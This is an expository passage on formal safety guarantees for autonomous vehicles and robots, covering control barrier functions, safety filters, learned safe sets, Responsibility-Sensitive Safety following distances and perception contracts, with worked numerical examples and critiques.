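The condition leaves the controller free inside the set, where it could accelerate all the way to the edge and then brake as hard as possible. Some older methods went to the other extreme and required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere. For this car that would mean full braking whenever it moved, even a kilometre from the wall. Ames and colleagues set out the compromise that most engineers now use, which lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In its simplest form the condition is

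ḣ ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the designers choose. Substituting the formula for ḣ and solving for u gives the least braking that the controller must apply while the car is moving:

u ≥ b(1 − γh/v)

The table shows this minimum, in metres per second squared, for b = 6 and a speed of 20 metres per second.

| Distance to the wall | h | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 | −2 | −10 |
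| 40 m | 6.7 m | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 33.3 m | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A negative entry means that the car may still accelerate by up to that amount. No entry exceeds 6, because the formula never requires more than b inside the set. Changing γ doesn't change the set, only how early the car begins to slow down. Arslan and Atanasov (2026) note in *Control Barrier Corridors* that the caution of such controllers depends heavily on this choice. The derivation also assumes that the controller checks the condition continuously. A controller that decides every half second needs an extra allowance, as the corridor robot did.

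Using the rule itself, h = d, gives a condition that does not constrain braking, because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later, through the speed. The derivative is ḣ = −v, which does not contain u. At the wall the condition becomes −v ≥ 0, which is false for any car still moving towards it, however hard it brakes. Further away it becomes v ≤ γd, and braking cannot change whether the car satisfies this at that moment.

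According to Ames and colleagues, most rules about a robot's position have this defect. To fix it, they differentiate a second time, so that u appears, and keep the car within a combined limit on speed and distance, v ≤ pd, where p is another number the designers choose. With p = 0.5 per second, the limit is d ≥ 2v, which drivers would recognise as a two-second gap.

### The safety filter

A *safety filter* sits between the brakes and the component that plans the car's driving. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that checks whether the proposed action is safe, a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, and an intervention rule that determines what happens when the monitor rejects an action.

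A barrier filter chooses the action closest to the planner's proposal, u₀, from the permitted actions that satisfy the barrier condition. It does this by picking the u that minimises (u − u₀)². For the car, this takes no search because the filter passes on u₀ or the minimum braking from the table, whichever is greater. With γ = 1 and the wall 40 metres away, the filter applies braking of 4 if the planner proposes coasting, but makes no change if the planner proposes braking at 5. The calculation is harder with several actuators and several barriers, but for many machines the conditions are linear in the action, and a computer can solve the problem at every control step.

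A reachability filter can be simpler. It leaves the planner's commands unchanged until V reaches zero, then switches to the fallback. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes this as the usual way to avoid needless caution far from danger. But according to Wang and colleagues, if the planner keeps heading for the edge, the filter can switch on and off rapidly and make the machine move erratically.

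Schoellig and colleagues describe a third design, the *predictive* filter, which avoids building a large set in advance. It accepts an action only if it can plan a safe route from the resulting state to a small set known to be invariant. For the car, the small set could be the states in which it is parked, and the filter would check whether the car can still stop after half a second of the planner's proposed action.

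These filters can be designed without knowing how the planner works, which makes them attractive for planners that engineers have trained and cannot inspect. But they still depend on b, the disturbance bound and the measured distance, so they cover only the worst case those values allow. It therefore seems too strong to call such a layer, as Weekly and Bayen do, "the only available complement" that gives a trained, uninspectable planner reliable worst-case behaviour.

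### What the designers choose

Designers choose the function h, the margin, the input limits and the bound on the disturbance. Each choice can go wrong in a different way, even when the mathematics is correct.

For a car that never exceeds 20 metres per second and has b = 6, every state that satisfies the two-second gap, d ≥ 2v, is inside the kernel. The rule is stricter than the stopping-distance rule, but the car can't always stay in the set it defines. At 20 metres per second and 40 metres, the car is on the edge of that set. To stay in it, the car must brake at 10 metres per second squared, and its brakes can manage only 6. No permitted action satisfies the filter's condition, so the optimisation has no solution, although the car could stop with 6.7 metres to spare.

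Lunardi and colleagues make the general point that a set lying entirely inside the viability kernel need not be control-invariant. The designers could repair this set by capping the speed at 12 metres per second, where the gap requires braking at 6 metres per second squared. If they leave it unchanged, they have to decide in advance what the car does when the filter finds no answer. Full braking works here. Another common choice is to let the optimiser violate the condition at a high penalty, which always produces an answer but gives up the guarantee.

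The margin matters because real systems sometimes end up slightly outside their set. According to Ames and colleagues, one benefit of barrier conditions is that they drive a system back in after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. But the car with h = d − v²/(2b) cannot get back in once h is negative, because even full braking only keeps h constant. If the designers subtract 5 metres from h, the car can brake fully after an error of 2 metres and still stop 3 metres from the wall.

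The same margin would prevent the car from reaching a charging point 1 metre from the wall. If the designers also assume a push of more than 6 metres per second squared towards the wall, even a parked car would slide into it, so the safe set is empty. The proof then holds vacuously, because no car can start in the set.

In *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023) simulate a pendulum that a motor holds upright while an unknown force of up to 2 newtons pushes it sideways. When the controller used the true bound on this disturbance, the pendulum stayed within its safe set. With half the true value, it left the set, and with double, it kept to a needlessly small part of the set. Alan and colleagues also derive how far outside the set a system can stray for a given underestimate. However, their theory does not account for limits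 on the motor's strength, and nobody can know how far off an estimate is without finding the true bound.

### Larger and learned safe sets

The smaller the safe set, the more often the filter interferes, so much recent research tries to enlarge it. In one approach, designers simulate an emergency manoeuvre from each state and record the smallest margin to failure along the way. Ames and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this smallest margin is a valid barrier function. For the car, full braking gives d − v²/(2b). A manoeuvre that brakes at 3 gives a smaller set, even if the car can brake at 6, because the calculation considers only that manoeuvre.

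Ong and colleagues reduce this loss by combining several manoeuvres, each leading to its own small safe set. They simulated a spacecraft around the asteroid Bennu that had to avoid a ring of debris and stay within 1,225 metres of the asteroid's centre. Its thrusters could accelerate it by only 0.25 millimetres per second squared, so each safe set was small. With a single set and no manoeuvre to enlarge it, the filter kept the craft away from the orbit its operators wanted. With four sets and four manoeuvres, the craft followed that orbit for a significant part of the mission and broke no rule. The filter checks each manoeuvre only at separate instants, and the proof assumes that nothing goes wrong between them.

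Robot arms have too many variables for a grid, so Lunardi and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the safe set. To train it, they computed 600,000 states on the edge of the true set, which took about ten hours on a 32-core machine. They then tested 100,000 states near the edge of the learned set, and a solver found no way to stay inside when starting from 0.91 per cent of them.

The learned set is therefore not control-invariant by the strict definition. Lunardi and colleagues suggest a looser requirement, which lets the system leave the set briefly as long as it can return. The car with the two-second gap shows why this can be enough. If it brakes fully from 40 metres, it leaves the set at once and re-enters it 2.7 seconds later, 8 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second. Under the loosest version of the requirement, only 0.02 per cent of the tested states failed.

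They also ran 400 simulated tasks in which the arm had to reach a target close to obstacles. Each controller repeatedly planned a short sequence of moves and carried out the first. When the controllers planned only 15 steps ahead (75 milliseconds), the one with no safe set hit an obstacle or a joint limit in almost 70 per cent of the tasks. A controller that always had to be able to stop by the end of its plan never failed, but its combined penalty for distance from the target and effort used was more than 30 per cent above the lowest possible.

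The controllers that used the learned set came between these two. When Lunardi and colleagues planned 45 steps ahead and shrank the set by more than 30 per cent as a margin, the best of these controllers failed in under 2 per cent of the tasks. The larger margins raised the controllers' extra cost from about 15 to about 18 per cent. That would be worthwhile for many robots, but a low measured failure rate does not prove safety. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that even their looser requirements are hard to verify in practice.

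Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, guarantees that the learned safe set never overlaps an obstacle the robot has detected, however badly the network has learned. Since V can never exceed the current distance to an obstacle, the network learns only the amount to subtract from that distance, and it is designed so that this amount is never negative. One of Derajić's methods handles systems with up to 13 state variables. In simulations and on real ground and flying robots, the learned sets avoided collisions better than rules based on distance alone.

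For the car at 20 metres per second with b = 6, the correct amount to subtract is 33.3 metres. A network that subtracted 25 would still exclude every state beyond the wall, as the design ensures, but it would class a car 30 metres away as safe even though that car would hit the wall at about 6 metres per second.

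## Assumptions about other road users

A proof about driving in traffic has to assume something about what other road users will do, because the car ahead may brake, swerve or roll backwards. The best-known attempt at such a proof is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts by giving up the guarantee that most passengers would want, that the car will never be in an accident.

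The counterexample is a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them steers into it, it cannot avoid a collision. The designers could forbid the car to enter such a position, but it will sooner or later end up there on any road with more than two lanes, so to obey the rule it could not drive at all.

### Never the cause

RSS guarantees instead that the car will never cause an accident. To define "cause", Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues borrow the duty of care from tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when they do something that could hurt others. A driver who prepared for everything that others could physically do would never set off, so a careful driver prepares for the worst that one can reasonably expect of them. The researchers condense this into five rules:

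1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" calls for a proof that a car follows these rules because it considers road testing hopeless at the scale required. It estimates that human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours and sets a target of one per billion hours for machines. To demonstrate that rate on the road, engineers would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the software.

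### The following distance

Courts can decide case by case what "reasonable" means, but a proof requires specific numbers. The first rule concerns two cars in one lane. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the car behind keeps accelerating throughout its response time before it brakes.

Let v₁ be the follower's speed and v₂ the speed of the car in front. Four more numbers describe what the two cars may do:

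- ρ is the follower's response time.
- a is the most it accelerates during that time.
- b₁ is the least it brakes afterwards.
- b₂ is the hardest that the car in front brakes.

While it responds, the follower covers v₁ρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v₁ + aρ. It needs another (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) to stop. The car in front stops within v₂²/(2b₂), and the follower has to come to rest behind it. The gap must therefore be at least

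d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 1 second, a = 3, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8 metres per second squared. The follower covers 31.5 metres while responding and 136.1 metres while braking. The car in front covers 56.3 metres while braking, so the follower must keep about 111 metres back.

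The rows of the table use different assumptions at the same speed. The last row uses sample values from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), which takes them from a study of recorded driving. The right-hand column shows how many cars per hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| ρ | a | b₁ | b₂ | Minimum distance | Cars per hour |
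|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3 | 4 | 8 | 111 m | 930 |
| 1 s | 3 | 4 | 6 | 93 m | 1,110 |
| 1 s | 3 | 2 | 8 | 248 m | 430 |
| 1 s | 3 | 4 | no limit | 168 m | 630 |
| 0.3 s | 2 | 4 | 8 | 70 m | 1,440 |

Drivers who keep a two-second gap leave 60 metres, and a lane of them carries about 1,660 cars an hour. Under every assumption in the table, that gap is too short to guarantee that they can stop in time. With no limit on b₂, the follower has to treat every car ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow.

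### The proper response and the proof

While the gap is at least d, the follower may drive freely. Under RSS, a shorter gap is dangerous and requires a *proper response*. For the first ρ seconds, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b₁ or more until the gap is at least d again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is shorter than d. The car in front must never brake harder than b₂.

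The proof is by induction, like the corridor robot's. The base case is the moment the follower first sets off, which it may do only with a sufficient gap. If the gap stays sufficient from then on, the cars never touch. Otherwise, the gap is d at the moment it becomes too short, which by the calculation above is just enough for the proper response even if the car in front brakes fully. So the follower either regains a sufficient gap or stops without a collision and waits for one. Once the gap is sufficient again, the same argument applies from that moment.

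In heavier traffic, the car does this calculation separately for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up to escape from one behind it. If it did, a car between a braking lorry and a speeding van could be required to brake and speed up at the same time.

Cars in neighbouring lanes must also keep a safe sideways distance, and two cars are in danger only when both this distance and the gap along the lane are too short. The proper response depends on which of the two became too short last. A driver who gets too close to the car ahead has to brake. A driver who swerves into the next lane 10 metres ahead of another car has to stop moving across. If the driver keeps moving across and the cars crash, that driver is responsible, even though the other car hits from behind. Rule 5 still requires the car behind to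 brake or swerve if that would prevent the crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users respond properly, no two of them ever collide. They call this result "utopia". Pedestrians count as road users, so the theorem does not cover a street where children fail to respond properly, for example by running after a ball.

### What RSS promises a pedestrian

Under RSS, road users are responsible for a crash if they failed to respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this to a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches the crossing on green. The car may keep its normal speed. It must brake if she steps out while it still has room to stop, but if she steps out later and the car hits her, "the vehicle is not responsible".

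At 50 kilometres an hour, with the values from the table's first row, the car needs about 51 metres to stop. The guarantee is therefore that the car will stop in time if the pedestrian steps out further away than that, and will avoid her if it can when she steps out nearer. The paper defines an evasive manoeuvre as one that prevents the collision altogether. If no such manoeuvre exists, the definitions do not require the car to brake to reduce the speed of impact. A sensible manufacturer would make it brake anyway, but the theorem holds whether or not it does.

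On a residential street the pedestrian has priority, so the car has to be more careful. The paper assumes that a pedestrian standing in the road accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, moving at most 50 centimetres. The car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. A child who accelerates at the same rate for a full second covers a metre, which takes her outside the circle.

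Sometimes nobody is responsible for a collision. Suppose a car is following another at the proper distance when the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car. The follower cannot stop in time and hits the stationary car. It is not at fault, because RSS allowed it to assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a proper distance. The driver who swerved broke that rule but was not part of the collision, and the researchers concede that it is unclear whether that driver is to blame. The follower's guarantee held even though it hit a car whose occupant had done nothing wrong.

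A collision-based definition of safety, such as the passive safety that Mitsch and colleagues proved for their robots, would count all these cases as failures if the car was moving. Defenders of RSS can reply that passive safety is feasible at walking pace in a corridor but not on a motorway. The two definitions also serve different people. Hasuo writes that manufacturers face unpredictable liability because nobody has settled where their responsibility ends, and that RSS offers a boundary. Pedestrians care more about how often cars hit them. Two fleets could both follow RSS perfectly and injure very different numbers of people, for example if only one slows down whenever somebody is standing near the kerb.

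Blame can also fall on the wrong driver. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a vehicle may depart from the proper response in a way that helps other road users. For instance, a driver might brake late because a motorcyclist has fallen off and is sliding along the road behind. If the driver then bumps the car in front, the driver is responsible under RSS.

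### Collisions during braking

The formula for d compares only the positions where the two cars stop. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that it therefore misses some collisions that happen before both cars have stopped.

Suppose a car with good brakes follows a loaded lorry, both at 30 metres per second. The car responds after 1 second without accelerating and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the lorry can manage only 4. The lorry needs 112.5 metres to stop, and the car needs 86.25, including the distance it travels before braking. The formula's result is negative, so it permits a gap of zero.

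But during the first second only the lorry is braking, and the gap shrinks by 2 metres. The car is then travelling at 30 metres per second and the lorry at 26. The gap shrinks by another 2 metres before their speeds match at 22, so the car needs a gap of 4 metres. If it starts 3 metres behind, it hits the lorry after about 1.3 seconds, although the formula puts its stopping point 29 metres behind the lorry's. Koopman and colleagues correct the formula by also calculating how much the gap shrinks before the speeds match, and using whichever is larger, that distance or the formula's.

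Hasuo stresses that the original proof requires b₁ to be smaller than b₂, so the follower's guaranteed braking must be weaker than the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The lorry example violates that condition, so the proof does not strictly cover it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention the condition only in the middle of the proof, not in their definition of the safe distance. The condition holds automatically if designers use one high value of b₂ for all traffic. It can fail if they adjust b₂ to the vehicle ahead so that the car can drive closer, as many of them would like to do.

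A machine-checked proof brings such conditions into the open. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, verified the rules for movement along a lane with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and their model lists b₁ < b₂ among its preconditions. For two cars travelling in the same direction, at positions x₁ and x₂, the main invariant is

x₁ + v₁²/(2b₁) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2b₂)

which means that the follower can always stop at or before the point where the car in front would stop. Strauss and Mitsch also generate monitors from the model, which check during a drive whether the cars are still moving as the model describes.

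Each RSS rule covers one kind of situation, such as following or crossing, and needs its own proof. Hasuo admits that the number of situations is huge. He suggests using the rules in a safety filter, which would take over in the situations they cover and leave the main controller in charge elsewhere. He also argues that a rule, once proved, stays proved, so the collection can only grow. That is true of the theorems, but the numbers in them can go out of date if, for instance, manufacturers fit better brakes.

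### Friction, slopes and ice

Koopman and colleagues also doubt that anyone can know b₁ and b₂ on a real road. Both depend on friction. The force that slows a car is at most μ times the force that presses it onto the road, and μ depends on both the tyres and the surface. For some materials μ exceeds 1, so nobody can put a firm limit on b₂ without restricting other people's tyres. Most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), but owners can fit stronger brakes, and braking also depends on the strength of the driver's leg.

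On a downhill slope, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards. If a surface allows braking at 4 metres per second squared on the flat, it allows only about 3 on a descent of 1 in 10. At 30 metres per second, with the other values from the table's first row, the follower then needs a following distance of 157 metres instead of 111 if the car in front has already reached level ground. On ice with μ = 0.1, braking on the same slope does not slow the car at all. Bends also reduce the grip available for braking. If the tyres can provide 5 metres per second squared in total and a bend requires 3 sideways, 4 remain for braking.

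The surface may also change while the car is braking. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice at the bottom. One car slides down the icy road and up the far side. A second car, following far behind, starts down on dry road, reaches the ice and slides to the bottom, where the first car slides backwards into it. Other events can break the assumptions more suddenly. A lorry may spill its cargo, as one carrying slime eels did, or a boulder may fall onto the road and stop the car in front faster than any brakes could.

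Assuming the worst everywhere would require gaps of a kilometre even on a dry summer day, which other drivers would hardly accept. Koopman and colleagues want to preserve *permissiveness*, the freedom to operate without violating the safety constraints. They propose dividing the car's operating conditions into many small regions, which they call micro operational design domains. Each region has its own limits on braking and other quantities, and its own proof for the worst case within those limits. The table shows part of their example, with both cars at 25 metres per second, a response time of half a second and acceleration of up to 0.3 g.

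| Hardest braking of the car in front | Follower brakes at 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | Follower brakes at 0.3–0.4 g | Follower brakes at 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| More than 1 g | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

The car has to work out which region it is in, and it may use indirect evidence. Before a bridge on a freezing night, it would switch to a region that allows for ice even if it had detected none. If a ball rolled into the street, it would switch to one that allows for a child running after it, and slow to a crawl. It would normally stop if it were outside all the regions. Manufacturers could begin with one cautious region, such as one limited to speeds under 20 kilometres an hour, and add faster ones as they finish the proofs.

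Koopman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. It does move it, and a mistake can be dangerous. A car that has wrongly selected the region for good dry road may follow at 41 metres when ice makes 695 necessary. But engineers have a narrower question to answer, whether this stretch of road lies within these limits, and they can test the worst case of each region on a track. The researchers leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

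### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values, because these values determine what every driver may assume about the others. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, is the closest thing to an agreed list of assumptions. According to IEEE's working group, it specifies, for a set of driving scenarios, the minimum assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers of safety models must consider. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the group for more than two years. IEEE (2022) reported that by June 2022 the group's acting chair came from Waymo and its secretary from Uber. They know the subject, but their employers benefit if the assumptions are easy to meet.

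*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only how road users move and leaves refinements to regulators or manufacturers. IEEE has since published guidance on choosing and validating the values (IEEE, 2024) and approved an amendment to the standard in 2025. But *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) argues that the standard includes no test of conformity, does not prescribe how the automated car should behave, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together.

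Suppose one manufacturer assumes that cars ahead never brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, and its car follows at 93 metres. The car in front, from another manufacturer, brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Both companies could call their figures reasonable. In the worst case the first manufacturer planned for, its car is accelerating when the other brakes, and it hits the other car at about 12 metres per second, or 44 kilometres an hour. If it had not been accelerating, it would have stopped 6 metres short.

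RSS avoids this conflict by forbidding the car in front from braking harder than the agreed b₂. Lowering b₂ from 8 to 6 lets the follower drive 19 metres closer, but the car in front then needs 19 metres more to stop for whatever is ahead of it. Koopman and colleagues warn that too strict a limit on braking would cause more crashes of other kinds.

Weast defends the approach in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020). He argues that if a car had to guarantee that it would never hit the one in front, it would have to keep a following distance everywhere that allowed for the car in front having the best brakes in the world, perhaps a racing car's. People do not drive like that, and what they consider a safe distance varies between countries. In his view, each society uses the parameters to set its own balance between safety and usefulness. A white paper from IEEE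 adds that formal models make an automated car's decisions more transparent.

This is the best argument for RSS, and it holds even if the numbers are wrong. A regulator who thinks 8 is too low for b₂ can raise it to 10 and see that each car in the first example must keep 11 metres further back. After a crash, investigators can check whether the car in front exceeded the limit. Neither is possible with a system that has learned its following distance for reasons nobody has written down. But people can debate b₂ usefully only if they know how often drivers exceed it, and they can't learn that from the word "reasonable".

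Recorded traffic can help set the limits assumed for other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) used the IEEE 2846 method to extract limits on road users' movements from recordings. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of nearby vehicles, infers their braking limits from their recent paths. Both rely on observed braking, which may be gentler than a driver is capable of. That may be good enough for a prediction, but a guarantee must cover the worst case, such as a driver who has braked gently all morning braking at 8 m/s² when a dog runs out.

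Other recent work adapts RSS to new uses. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that run some of their computing on remote machines. Network delay lengthens ρ, and in the first example each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 6 metres to the distance. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult situations for testing, found the standard distances too cautious for this purpose because a car can often still avoid a crash after the gap has fallen below d. It uses distances closer to the physical limits instead.

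*VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews studies that fitted the RSS parameters to average human driving and reports that the fitted values may be too risky in bad conditions and too timid in normal ones. It proposes adjusting the car's safety margins while it drives, using a model that interprets images and language. This could make the car safer on ice and less timid in good weather. It would also weaken Weast's defence, because the public can't debate a value of b₂ that a neural network has just chosen from a picture of the road, as it could a published value.

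## Whether the assumptions hold: sensing and operating conditions

The safe sets so far contain true states, but a controller has only an estimate of the distance to the car ahead, which software computes from camera images, radar echoes or laser scans. The proven guarantee can therefore fail even when every other driver behaves as assumed, because the controller acts on an estimated state that may differ from the true one.

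Take the earlier car, which travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and needs 33.3 metres to stop. Write d̂ for the measured distance, and suppose the measurement is never wrong by more than e. The true distance may be as small as d̂ − e, so the controller must keep

d̂ − e ≥ v²/(2b)

With e = 2 metres, the car has to start braking at a reading of 35.3 metres instead of 33.3, so the usable set shrinks by e. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a poor speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can obey the limit by keeping the needle 5 below it.

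Suppose a lorry has stopped 40 metres ahead in fog and the detector misses it. If the nearest object it detects is a road sign 150 metres away, the distance error is 110 metres. If it detects nothing, there is no reading from which to subtract a margin. Designers could cover every such miss only by treating all road that looks empty as blocked, and then the car would never set off. There is therefore no useful error bound e for missed objects, and the proof must include the assumption that the detector does not miss them.

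When perception error can be bounded, a single bound for all states is often too conservative, because errors vary with distance and viewing angle. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives each region of the state space its own bound. Conformal prediction ranks past errors and picks a bound that a chosen share of new errors should fall within. This makes the proof less conservative, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic, because some errors will exceed the bound.

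### Barrier functions that tolerate error

A safety filter that uses the estimate d̂ in place of the true value d can permit an action that is unsafe in the true state. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) simulated a robot in a corridor and gave its controller estimates that always placed the robot further inside the safe set than it was. With an ordinary barrier function, errors of 0.1 were enough to make the robot leave a corridor 2 units wide.

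An older remedy, the measurement-robust barrier function, builds a known error bound into the filter's condition. It keeps the robot in the original safe set while the bound holds and promises nothing once an error exceeds it. Nanayakkara and colleagues wanted a filter that designers could build without knowing the bound. They reasoned that a wrong estimate makes the controller choose a different action from the one it would have chosen with the true state, and that this does most harm where the action has most effect on h. If s measures that effect, their condition, in a simple form, is

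ḣ ≥ −γh + γ₁s + γ₂s²

The number γ₁ determines how much error the robot can tolerate and still stay in the original safe set. For larger errors, up to a limit, the robot stays in a somewhat bigger set, and γ₂ determines how fast that set grows with the error. Designers still need the error bound to calculate which set the robot will stay in.

More caution does not always help. With γ₁ and γ₂ both at 2 and an error of only 0.1, the robot kept to the middle of the corridor and did not try to follow its planned path. Very large values make the controller react so sharply to small changes in the estimate that it tolerates less error. The researchers' guarantee that such a filter exists also holds only if the motors and brakes have no limits. The car's safe set ends at the last point from which it can stop, so a slightly bigger set includes states in which a crash is unavoidable.

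### Perception contracts

Engineers cannot prove that the detector finds every lorry, because nobody can define a lorry in terms of pixels. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that a colour image of only 224 by 224 pixels has about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Hsieh therefore treats the camera and the neural network as one component that reports a position. Engineers can then compare the reported position with the true one and ignore the pixels.

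Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, to which Hsieh belonged, developed this idea into *perception contracts*. A contract M assigns to each true state x a set of acceptable readings M(x), for example every distance within 2 metres of the true one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- *Conformance*: in every permitted state and environment, the reading lies in M(x).
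- *Correctness*: whichever readings from M(x) the controller receives, the system satisfies its safety requirement.

Correctness can be proved by the usual methods, because the neural network plays no part in it. Conformance has to be tested. If a share p̂ of n random samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and other software works out the aircraft's position from them. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within a series of shrinking boxes as it descends. The researchers varied the brightness of the light and the sun's angle. They wanted at least 90 per cent conformance, estimated to within one percentage point with 99.9 per cent confidence,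 which takes about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, of which 92.4 per cent conformed.

The proof failed when it had to cover the full range of light. An algorithm then repeatedly removed the conditions with the worst readings, fitted a new contract and retried the proof, which succeeded after 12 rounds. By then the algorithm had removed much of the very dim and very bright light, as well as some conditions of ordinary brightness in which glare from the sun hid the runway. The aircraft could land in dimmer light with the sun at the same angles. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions were safe, and 8 of 10 in the removed conditions failed.

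The theorem requires every reading to conform. During the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 readings did not, or about 14 per landing. So the theorem does not strictly cover all of those landings, and their safety is partly evidence that the aircraft can survive a few bad readings. Thirty successes in a row also rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). Li and colleagues add that their statistics apply only while operating conditions follow the same distribution as the samples.

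A contract specifies which readings each true state can produce, but a moving car has to infer the state from a reading. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, invert the contract to find the states that could have produced a given reading. If a reading of 40 metres could come from any true distance between 34 and 46, the controller acts as if the distance were 34. They tested this in 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers that all used the RSS formula for emergency braking. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the real camera software it was safe in 9, all in clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane.

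The correction made 33 of the 45 failed scenarios safe and lengthened those trips by only 2.8 per cent on average. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the range that the reversed contract gave. The detectors date from 2018 and 2023, so the number of failures does not show how often current cars would fail. The comparison is still useful because the same controllers went from 54 safe runs to 9 when only the perception changed.

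### Deriving the assumption from the safety rule

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues start with a safety rule and work out which neural network outputs would keep the system within it. They studied an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, using a neural network called TaxiNet to estimate its distance from the centre line and its angle to it. The safety rule requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction.

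The researchers leave the network out of their model and let the estimates take any value. They compute which sequences of estimates could make the controller break a rule, and permit all the others. The result is the *weakest assumption*, because it restricts the network no more than safety requires. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is to the left, in the middle or to the right, and points left, straight ahead or right, which gives nine possible estimates. Suppose it is to the right and pointing right. It has to turn left. The controller does so for the correct estimate and for two wrong ones, "right, pointing straight ahead" and "middle, pointing right", so the network can make either of those mistakes without danger.

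The assumption can also run as a monitor on the aircraft, using only the network's estimates. The monitor works even if those estimates are badly wrong, because the modelled aircraft moves exactly as the controller commands, so the commands determine its position. On a real taxiway, a crosswind or a slippery patch would make the aircraft move differently from what the controller commanded. The guarantee therefore covers any error by the network but depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion.

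When an estimate violates the assumption, the system has to abort. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates from 11,108 images to calculate that the probability of at least one violation approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly with a more accurate network. A monitor that aborts on every violation may therefore be safe but interrupt the aircraft too often to be practical.

Each group criticises the other's method. Păsăreanu and colleagues object that an assumption fitted to data gives only a probabilistic result, and Li and colleagues object that a weakest assumption ignores the actual perception system. Both are correct, and the methods work well together. Engineers can use the safety rule to derive what the network must output, then test how often it does. Barrier functions instead change what the controller does when the estimate is somewhat wrong.

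### Operating conditions and unknown hazards

All these results apply only within an operational design domain, the conditions under which designers claim a system is safe. The light and sun angles that remained after Li and colleagues' 12 rounds would form a small domain. An engineer relying on common sense might have defined the domain as "normal daylight", which includes the patch of glare. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the domain into smaller ones, but this helps only if somebody knows where the boundaries should be.

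A car can be dangerous within its domain even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses this case. It defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification leaves something out or the equipment does not perform well enough. An example is a working camera that cannot see through fog. The software vendor itemis notes that adding a second camera of the same type would not help, because it would have the same weakness.

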